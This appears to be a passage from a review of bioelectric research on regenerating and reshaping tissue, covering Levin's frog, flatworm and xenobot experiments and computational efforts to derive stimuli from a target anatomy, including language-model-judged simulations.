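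In this experiment, Pai and colleagues injected a label along with the mRNA and found it in all of the extra eye tissue. They concluded that the injected cells themselves had become eye cells. They did not report that these cells recruited uninjected neighbours to help build the eye, though popular accounts often say so. Only a small fraction of the injected cells became eye cells, and Pai and colleagues suggested that the voltages of the rest had fallen outside a narrow range.

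### Sharpening a pattern to repair a brain

Brain development depends on a voltage difference between the future brain and the cells around it. In a frog embryo, the future brain cells are at roughly −50 millivolts, while the surrounding cells are close to zero. In *HCN2 Rescues brain defects by enforcing endogenous voltage pre-patterns*, Pai, Pietak and colleagues (2018) exposed embryos to nicotine, which reduced this difference by making the future brain about 15 millivolts less negative. About 55% of these tadpoles had major brain defects, such as a missing forebrain, compared with 6% of the unexposed ones.

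A computer simulation suggested that an ion channel called HCN2, found mainly in the adult heart and nervous system, would restore the contrast. The team injected mRNA for the channel into both cells of two-cell embryos so that it would be present throughout the body. The exposed embryos then developed normal brain anatomy, and as tadpoles they learned almost as well as unexposed ones.

HCN2 acts only where it is needed, so researchers did not have to target it to the right cells. *HCN2 Channel-Induced Rescue of Brain Teratogenesis via Local and Long-Range Bioelectric Repair*, a 2020 follow-up, explains that the channel opens in cells between −40 and −70 millivolts and stays closed in less negative ones. It therefore makes the future brain more negative without changing the surrounding cells. HCN2 can restore a faded pattern but could not create a different one, because its effect depends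 on the voltage pattern already present in the embryo.

An earlier experiment by Levin's group comes closer to repairing a genetic fault with voltage. *Nature's Electric Potential*, a 2017 review, describes tadpoles that lacked a forebrain because they had received an overactive form of Notch, a protein that controls development. Adding a potassium channel that made the cells more negative restored the forebrain. If overactive Notch is a hardware fault, the experimenters corrected its effects through software, but they did so by adding a channel that is also hardware.

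### Triggers for legs and tails

Drugs can change a tissue's voltage without adding a protein. *Xenopus* tadpoles temporarily lose the ability to regrow their tails, and a cocktail containing monensin, which carries sodium into cells, restores it. The same cocktail makes a tadpole's amputated leg regrow at an age when it normally would not. The new legs had working muscles, touch-sensitive nerves and toenails, according to Physics Today's *Bioelectric signaling controls tissue shape and structure*, although the applied signal contained no information about these structures.

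Monensin therefore selects a programme that the cells at the wound already have. Levin regards this as a strength, and in *Bioelectric networks* (2023) he compares it to the nervous system, where a simple stimulus can set off a complicated behaviour. A trigger might be all a surgeon needs to replace a patient's lost leg with an ordinary one, but a user who drew a limb with seven toes would need some way to specify the number of toes.

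Levin's group has also regrown legs in adult frogs, which normally replace an amputated leg with a spike of cartilage. In a 2022 experiment led by Nirosha Murugan, the team fitted the stump with a silicone cap, the BioDome, containing a silk gel and five drugs. The frogs wore the cap for 24 hours, and the leg grew for 18 months. Silver's announcement for Tufts, *Achieving a milestone, scientists regrow frog's lost leg*, describes the result as a functional, "nearly complete" limb. Several of the new toes had no bone. Freethink's *"BioDome" triggers near-complete limb regeneration in frogs* reports that frogs given the cap without the drugs did slightly better than untreated ones, so the drugs accounted for most of the improvement.

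The brief treatment supports Levin's view that cells can keep building long after a short signal ends. It is weak evidence about voltage, because none of the five drugs acts mainly on ion channels. *Limb-localized induction of regeneration reshapes brain and amputation-site transcriptional states* (Russell, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists them as growth hormone, retinoic acid, a nerve growth factor called BDNF, the anti-inflammatory resolvin D5, and 1,4-DPCA, which limits scarring. Russell and colleagues reanalysed tissue from the 2022 experiment and found less activity in genes associated with scarring at the treated stumps, as well as changes in gene activity in the frogs' brains. They had no samples from frogs that wore an empty cap, so they could not separate the effects of the drugs from those of the device.

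### Rearranged faces and new bodies

Cells also reach unusual results without a signal for a particular form, as in the tadpoles with scrambled faces. In 2012, Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin measured the same *Xenopus* tadpoles as they grew and found that misshapen jaws and gill arches became more normal over the first few months. The researchers proposed that each structure measures its position relative to nearby organs and adjusts it. If they are right, an engineer who wanted a different face might have to change many local relationships instead of one stored picture.

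In xenobots, cells build something other than their species' normal body. Researchers at Tufts and the University of Vermont took cells from early frog embryos and let them develop away from the rest of the animal. Cells that would have become skin formed small balls that swam by beating the cilia, or tiny hairs, that covered them. Anthrobots, which Levin's group introduced in 2023, grow from adult human airway cells. Some moved across a scratch in a layer of human nerve cells and settled there, and the nerve cells beneath them grew back across the gap.

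Nobody edited the genomes of these frog and human cells, so both constructs support the claim that one genome is compatible with more than one body. They provide less evidence about how to choose the body. The cells could already make cilia, which tadpole skin and human airways both use, and the researchers changed the cells' surroundings and observed what the cells built. A computer designed the shape of some early xenobots, but the researchers produced it by carving the tissue by hand.

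### Does voltage instruct cells or permit them to act?

Developmental biologists distinguish instructive signals from permissive ones. An instructive signal determines which of several things a cell will do. A permissive signal must be present before the cell can do what other factors have already determined. Levin's group calls voltage instructive. An anatomical compiler would need voltage to be instructive, because a permissive signal could only allow or prevent one result.

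The extra eyes partly support Levin. Cells on a tadpole's gut would not normally become eyes, and voltages above or below the right range did not work. But a voltage that merely triggers eye development might also have to fall within a narrow range. A more convincing experiment would show that different voltages applied to the same tissue produce an eye, an ear or a limb. The flatworms come closest, because changing the voltage at a wound can determine whether a head or a tail grows there, but those are only two options, and the worm can already build both.

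Some of the best recent evidence comes from outside Levin's group. Harn, Yu and colleagues at the University of Southern California grew feather buds on patches of skin from chicken embryos that normally stay bare, by applying drugs that interfere with calcium signalling (*Bioelectric state transitions enable de novo feather bud formation in developing skin*, 2026). Calcium activity first fell, then rose above its original level as the cells made more ion channels. Electric current began to flow into the skin before the buds appeared. A drug that blocks potassium channels almost eliminated the current and stopped new buds from forming.

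Harn and colleagues describe the altered skin as being in a "permissive bioelectric state". They propose that electrical activity helps determine whether the tissue crosses a threshold, after which well-known chemical signals such as Sonic hedgehog build the bud. Different combinations of drugs also changed the number, size and shape of the buds, so the electrical state affected more than whether a bud formed. An engineer might be able to produce more or larger feathers this way, but nothing in the experiment suggests how to produce a scale or a hair instead.

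Other independent work also gives voltage a real but limited role. *The Flatworm Macrostomum lignano Is a Powerful Model Organism for Ion Channel and Stem Cell Research* (2012) recounts how Marsh and Beams used electricity in the 1940s and 1950s to control which end of a flatworm fragment became the head. Several groups have found that mutations affecting potassium channels make zebrafish grow oversized fins. *Membrane potential drives the exit from pluripotency and cell fate commitment via calcium and mTOR* (2022) links voltage to the point at which embryonic cells that could become almost anything commit to a particular fate. These results make it hard to dismiss voltage as a by-product of development, but no independent laboratory appears to have repeated any of Levin's most striking findings: the lasting two-headed change, the borrowed head shapes or the HCN2 repair.

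Durant and colleagues, in Levin's group, expect voltage to act through the genes that build a head. They argue that it is useful because an experimenter can change it without first identifying all of those genes, so even a permissive signal could be medically valuable. The disagreement matters much more for building an anatomy for which the tissue has no existing programme, and none of these experiments produced a form from an arbitrary drawing.

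### Progress in mammals

Mammals may be able to rebuild more than they usually do. *Unlocking the power of limb regeneration with mouse models* (Rozenbaum, 2026) describes work published in *Nature Communications* in which mice regrew a complete amputated digit, including its bone, joints, ligaments and tendons. A two-stage treatment, with no added stem cells, made cells at the wound form a blastema, the mass of growing cells from which a salamander builds a new limb. This is encouraging for Levin's medical hopes, whether or not voltage is the best way to start regeneration.

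Deer provide some evidence that mammals can store a changed pattern. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin points out that a wound to an antler can cause an extra branch to grow at the same place in later years, even though the deer has shed the original antlers. He infers that cells in the scalp remember where the damage occurred. The anatomy changes lastingly while the genome stays the same, but the observation does not show what stores the memory.

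After the 2022 frog experiment, Levin's group planned to try its leg treatment in mice, and it had begun by the time Freethink covered the work. The researchers expected mice to be much harder because frogs already regrow something after losing a leg. Russell and colleagues say the BioDome can alter healing in mice, but the 18 months of patterned regrowth they describe took place in frogs.

None of these methods has reached human patients. Doctors do apply electrical stimulation to wounds, but this does not set the resting potentials of cells to specify an organ. Durant and colleagues see a possible shortcut in the many approved drugs that act on ion channels and pumps. Researchers would still have to find out which of these drugs produces a useful pattern in a human limb, and whether it also affects the heart and brain, which depend on the same kinds of channels.

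Morphoceuticals, a company Levin founded with the bioengineer David Kaplan, aims to develop the frog-leg treatment for clinical use, according to Tufts University's *Setting the Regenerative Process in Motion*. Levin's laboratory has research agreements with Morphoceuticals and another company, Astonishing Labs.

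## Attempts to compute the signal from the goal

An anatomical compiler would need a language for stating the goal and a model that predicts what each stimulus will do. It would then have to work backwards from the goal to find a stimulus, deliver that stimulus to the right cells, and check what they built. In most of the experiments in the previous section, people stated the goal, predicted the effects and chose the stimulus using experience and guesswork, although a simulation did suggest the HCN2 channel.

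Levin's group had already completed a small version of the whole sequence in living tadpoles. In *Discovering novel phenotypes with automatically inferred dynamic models*, Lobo, Lobikin and Levin (2017) studied a treatment that makes the pigment cells of *Xenopus* multiply and invade other tissues, much as melanoma cells do. In every earlier experiment, a tadpole's pigment cells had either all converted or all stayed normal, and the team wanted a tadpole in which only some converted. A machine-learning method had already fitted a model of 14 equations to the results of 20 experiments. The team used this model to simulate all 576 possible treatments with up to three reagents, 100 times each. The model predicted partial conversion for only one treatment, a combination of two drugs and an injected messenger RNA.

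When the team tried it on 167 embryos, 22% became partly converted tadpoles, 54% converted fully and 24% stayed normal. The model had correctly predicted partial conversion, which nobody had seen before, but it had predicted it in 75% of cases. The goal was also easy to state and search for, since it concerned pigment cells rather than anatomy and any result between the two known extremes would count.

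### Why the backward step is hard

A computer can try 576 treatments one by one. But a sheet of 100 cells, each at one of three voltages, has $3^{100}$ possible patterns, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$, without counting the choice of how long to hold each one. The search therefore needs a way to tell which patterns are worth trying.

A second difficulty is that different mechanisms can produce the same form. Guo, Nitzan and Brenner (2021), in *Programming cell growth into different cluster shapes using diffusible signals*, simulated a flat cluster of cells that secrete chemicals and respond to them. In one version, every cell secretes a chemical that inhibits growth. The chemical is most dilute at the tip, so only the tip grows and the cluster becomes a rod. In another, one chemical promotes growth and a second shuts down its production everywhere except near the tip, which also produces a protrusion.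 A drug that blocked the growth-controlling chemical would let the whole cluster grow in the first version and stop growth in the second. An engineer with only a picture of the rod could not predict which would happen.

This matters less to someone designing cells from scratch, who needs only one mechanism that works. Levin's compiler would have to use the mechanism a tissue already has.

### From sentences to simulated cells

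Nam Le and Josh Bongard at the University of Vermont, working with Levin and others, have tried to let users state the goal in ordinary language. The first study in the series, *Giving Simulated Cells a Voice* (Le, Erikson and colleagues, May 2025), used a language model to turn a prompt into 768 numbers. A small neural network turned those numbers into a grid of arrows that pushed 100 simulated cells around a box. A separate AI model that interprets images then labelled the result "clustering" or "scattering".

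The team scored each network by how often the label matched the prompt over 30 runs. An evolutionary algorithm made random changes to the network and kept those that did not lower its score. This method was enough for coarse grids of arrows. On a five-by-five grid, it drew the cells closer together but struggled to gather them into one cluster. An algorithm that also combined pairs of networks did better.

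The May version of ZapGPT used a hand-written scoring rule and a judge that could give only one-word answers. In *ZapGPT* (September 2025), Le, Erickson and colleagues replaced both with a model that describes the final image and rates from 0 to 1 how well it matches the prompt. They trained the network on a single instruction, "form a cluster", and then tried eight others. The cells moved closer together for all four clustering prompts and farther apart for three of the four scattering prompts.

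The exception was "Drift apart from one another". The cells did not move significantly farther apart, yet the judge gave the results an average score of 0.93. The other scattering results also call for some caution, because a network trained only to cluster cells could not have learned to scatter them. Many fields that fail to gather the cells might push them against the walls instead.

These simulations also leave out the distinctive part of Levin's proposal, which is that cells have a setpoint that can be changed to give them a new goal. The simulated cells have no setpoint. The arrows move them directly, and the cells do nothing on their own except push apart when they get too close.

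### One electrical pulse and 155 xenobots

In October 2026, Le, Blackiston and colleagues applied the method to living material in *Toward Controlling Biology with Language*. They ran no new experiments, but analysed archived recordings of 155 xenobots that had each received one 20-milliamp electrical pulse lasting between 1 and 327 seconds. They tracked each bot before and after its pulse, and ignored the frames in between because the electrodes produced bubbles and the electric field disturbed the dish.

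Of the bots, 121 were moving when the pulse began. None of the 22 that received 30 seconds or less stopped within ten minutes of the pulse. The proportion rose through 10 of 22, 14 of 30 and 20 of 28 as the pulses got longer, and reached 17 of 19 for pulses above 220 seconds. Le and colleagues describe such relationships with a dose curve:

$$P = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 z), \qquad z = \frac{\log d - m}{s}.$$

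Here $P$ is the probability that a bot follows the instruction, and $d$ is the duration of the pulse. The mean and standard deviation of $\log d$ across the bots are $m$ and $s$, so $z$ is 0 for a typical pulse and 1 for a pulse one standard deviation longer. Because of the logarithm, going from 10 seconds to 20 counts as much as going from 100 to 200. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts any number into a probability, with $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. The coefficient $\beta_0$ sets the probability for a typical pulse. The coefficient $\beta_1$ determines how steeply the probability changes with duration, and is positive for "stop" and negative for "keep moving".

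The curve fitted to the measured stops gives a bot a 0.02 probability of stopping after a 5-second pulse, 0.35 after 60 seconds and 0.76 after 240 seconds. On this curve, each doubling of the pulse length multiplies the odds of stopping by about 2.4, and the probability reaches 0.5 at roughly 97 seconds.

To connect the curve to language, the team trained a small network to take a numerical encoding of an instruction and return $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$. They wrote 176 instructions, including impossible ones such as "make it photosynthesise", and kept 62 out of training. They had Claude Opus 5.5, a commercial AI model, score how well each bot's behaviour matched each instruction, using plots of the bot's speed and path but not the duration of its pulse. Networks trained on these scores predicted the measured behaviour as well as networks trained on the measurements did.

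The judge's accuracy depended on what its plots showed. When the plots omitted the direction of turning, the judge did worse than chance at scoring whether a bot had reversed direction. Its scores became accurate once the team added that information. The judge also exposed a weakness in the team's own labels, which counted a bot as stopped if it paused for two minutes and then swam off as fast as before.

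The network chose the right dose for all 26 unseen instructions about stopping, continuing to move or moving faster, including ten negative ones such as "never let it come to rest". But the planner picks the duration with the highest probability, and because that probability only rises or only falls with duration, it always picks either 1 second or 330 seconds. Random guessing between the two would be right about 13 times. The difficult part was interpreting the sentence. With a different language encoder, only 17 or 18 choices were right, including 5 of the 10 for negative instructions.

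Le and colleagues also propose a planner that would return the shortest pulse with a chosen probability of success, or no pulse if none in the range is long enough. On the fitted curve, a 75% chance of stopping would require a pulse of about 230 seconds. A 90% chance would require about 540 seconds, which is longer than any pulse in the archive, so the planner should return no pulse. The team has not tested this version or applied any planned dose to a new bot.

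About 17% of bots reversed their turning direction regardless of the pulse's duration, and duration did not affect how likely initially motionless bots were to begin moving. An interface could use these findings to warn users when they ask for a change that the pulse cannot control.

The archive also contains no recordings of bots that were never stimulated. Xenobots change speed on their own over tens of minutes, and when the researchers marked imaginary pulses in the recordings made before stimulation, tests that should have flagged 5% of them flagged at least 21%. The evidence therefore compares long pulses only with short ones, and giving a bot 1 second of current to keep it moving may be equivalent to leaving it alone. It is also unclear whether a long pulse changes something that the cells regulate or merely impairs them, although 36 of the 81 bots that stopped moved again later.

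All of these goals were movements, and none required the cells to build anything. An engineer can score a movement such as stopping from a track within minutes, but an organ takes weeks or months to grow and many numbers to describe. An engineer who can vary only the length of one pulse controls only one number.

### Computing a shape

Some researchers have worked on shape directly, though only in simulations. Guo and colleagues calculated how many chemical signals their simulated cells would need in order to grow a given number of protrusions. One growth inhibitor produces a single rod. If the growing cells also secrete a second inhibitor, it can suppress growth in the middle of the growing region and split it, giving up to three protrusions. Each further inhibitor can split the regions again, so with $q$ inhibitors, where $q$ is at least 2, the maximum is

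$$3 \times 2^{q-2}.$$

By this formula, a hand with five fingers needs at least three inhibitors and a foot with seven toes needs at least four. Controlling the lengths of different sets of protrusions takes more signals. The formula applies to this way of splitting a growing region. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that chemicals that form patterns spontaneously could produce many protrusions with fewer signals, but they expect that approach to need fine-tuning.

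Their cells also have no target morphology to restore. A straight cut across the rod lets cells at both corners escape the inhibitor, so the rod grows two tips, while a curved cut produces only one. An axolotl's leg, by contrast, grows back to the same shape wherever the surgeon cuts it.

Guo and colleagues chose their growth rules by hand and then simulated the results. Deshpande, Mottes and colleagues (2024), in *Engineering morphogenesis of cell clusters with differentiable programming*, automated this choice. Their program simulates growing cells, measures how far the result is from the goal, and calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the error. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly and repeats the process. Engineers use the same method to train neural networks, and it avoids testing every combination of parameters. Cell division in the simulation is partly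 random, so the program also raises the probability of divisions that led to good results.

One goal was a cluster stretched along a line. In every run, the program arrived at cells that divide less when they detect a chemical from the base, which concentrates growth at the far end. Another goal was a balance between two cell types, starting from 4 cells of one and 16 of the other. The program found several solutions, which shared a core set of connections but varied in others, giving six possible combinations. Each solution is a network of genes, so a biologist would have to engineer the cells to use it, whereas Levin's compiler would not change their DNA.

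Newer software has made the backward step more general. *VertAX* (2026) simulates sheets of tissue, lets a user write the goal as almost any function of the tissue's final state, and finds parameters that bring the tissue close to that goal. *TI$^2$PS* (2026) trains a model to map the position and type of every cell in a pattern directly to simulator parameters that describe how each pair of cell types interacts. Both let a user specify the goal precisely and work backward from it to parameters, but someone would still have to find a stimulus, such as a drug or voltage, that gave real cells those parameters.

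### Handles for size in a simulated tissue

Hartl and colleagues come closest to a simple control for a whole shape. They used neural cellular automata, which are grids of simulated cells that all run the same small neural network and respond only to their neighbours. Such a grid can grow from one cell into a picture, in this case an emoji. The network has 12,416 parameters, and changing them without coordination usually ruins the picture.

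The team looked for a coordinated change that would alter only the picture's size. Most of the network's parameters are weights, arranged in two tables. For each table $W$, the team trained a column of numbers $A$ and a row of numbers $B$, and replaced the table with

$$W + \beta AB.$$

Multiplying a column by a row produces a full table of changes, called a rank-one matrix, so a few numbers can adjust thousands of weights together. Changing the width took 320 numbers, or 2.6% of the network's parameter count, and changing the height took another 320. The remaining number, $\beta$, controls how much the size changes. It is proportional to the logarithm of the change in size, so doubling the width and halving it require values of $\beta$ with equal magnitude and opposite sign.

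Hartl and colleagues trained the two dials on 25 versions of one blue fish. The dials also worked at sizes outside the training range and, without further training, on a lizard and a fire extinguisher. This transfer depends on every picture's network being a modified copy of the same base network. Separately trained networks can grow the same picture with differently arranged weights, so a dial made for one would probably fail on another. If tissues are similar in this respect, a control discovered in frogs would work in mice only to the extent that the two species share the relevant regulation.

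The team then trained about 25,000 networks on the same base and compared them. They found more dials, including one that adds a black outline and another that splits a picture into two copies. They also found a second way to change the width, which had almost nothing in common with the first and also changed the brightness. Either could make a fish wider, but someone looking only at the wider fish would not know which had been used. The ability to regenerate is much closer to what a surgeon would want than a change of width, but a first attempt to find a dial that would give it to non-regenerating networks did not produce one that worked generally.

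These dials change the rules that every cell follows, and the rules must stay changed while the picture grows. On Levin's strong reading, however, a temporary signal should be enough. Hartl and colleagues cite other work on cellular automata that comes closer to this, in which researchers keep the network fixed and change the information its cells receive. They list an anatomical compiler as future work and suggest building it like an image generator, with a prompt as input and a developmental programme as output.

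### Which steps are missing

*AI-Driven Control of Bioelectric Signalling for Real-Time Topological Reorganization of Cells* (Carvalho, 2025) proposes a system that would cover all five steps. An AI program would train on a simulation, then apply a pattern of voltages to a damaged fruit-fly heart through a three-dimensional array of electrodes. After each action, it would measure the heart, compare its shape and voltages with those of healthy hearts, and choose the next action. No other system described here would correct itself this way while the tissue was responding. The paper reports expected outcomes but no results, and it is uncertain whether electrodes outside the cells could hold each cell at a chosen resting potential.

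| Work | Goal | Predictive model | Backward step | Delivery | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobo and colleagues | Partly converted pigment cells | Equations fitted to tadpole experiments | Trying all 576 treatments | Drugs and injected RNA | Living tadpoles |
| Le and colleagues, May 2025 | Short prompt | Simulated cells | Evolved network | Missing | AI labels for simulations |
| Le and colleagues, September 2025 | Free-form prompt | Simulated cells | Evolved network | Missing | AI ratings of simulations |
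| Le and colleagues, October 2026 | Sentence about movement | Dose curve | Choice of 1 or 330 seconds | Past pulses only | Archived recordings only |
| Guo and colleagues | Number and shape of protrusions | Simulated growth | Done by hand | Missing | Simulation only |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Numerical score | Simulated growth | Gradual adjustment of a gene network | Missing | Simulation only |
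| Hartl and colleagues | Target picture | Neural cellular automaton | Training of rank-one changes | Missing | Simulation only |
| Carvalho | Healthy heart | Planned | Planned | Planned | Planned |

The hardest missing piece to develop is a model that predicts the anatomy a living tissue will build after a given stimulus. Without one, the search has to rely on real experiments. ZapGPT needed 50 generations of 15 candidates to learn one instruction, which is practical when each trial is a short simulation. The frog legs in the BioDome experiment grew for 18 months, so a search of 50 generations would take 75 years, even if all 15 candidates in each generation grew at once.
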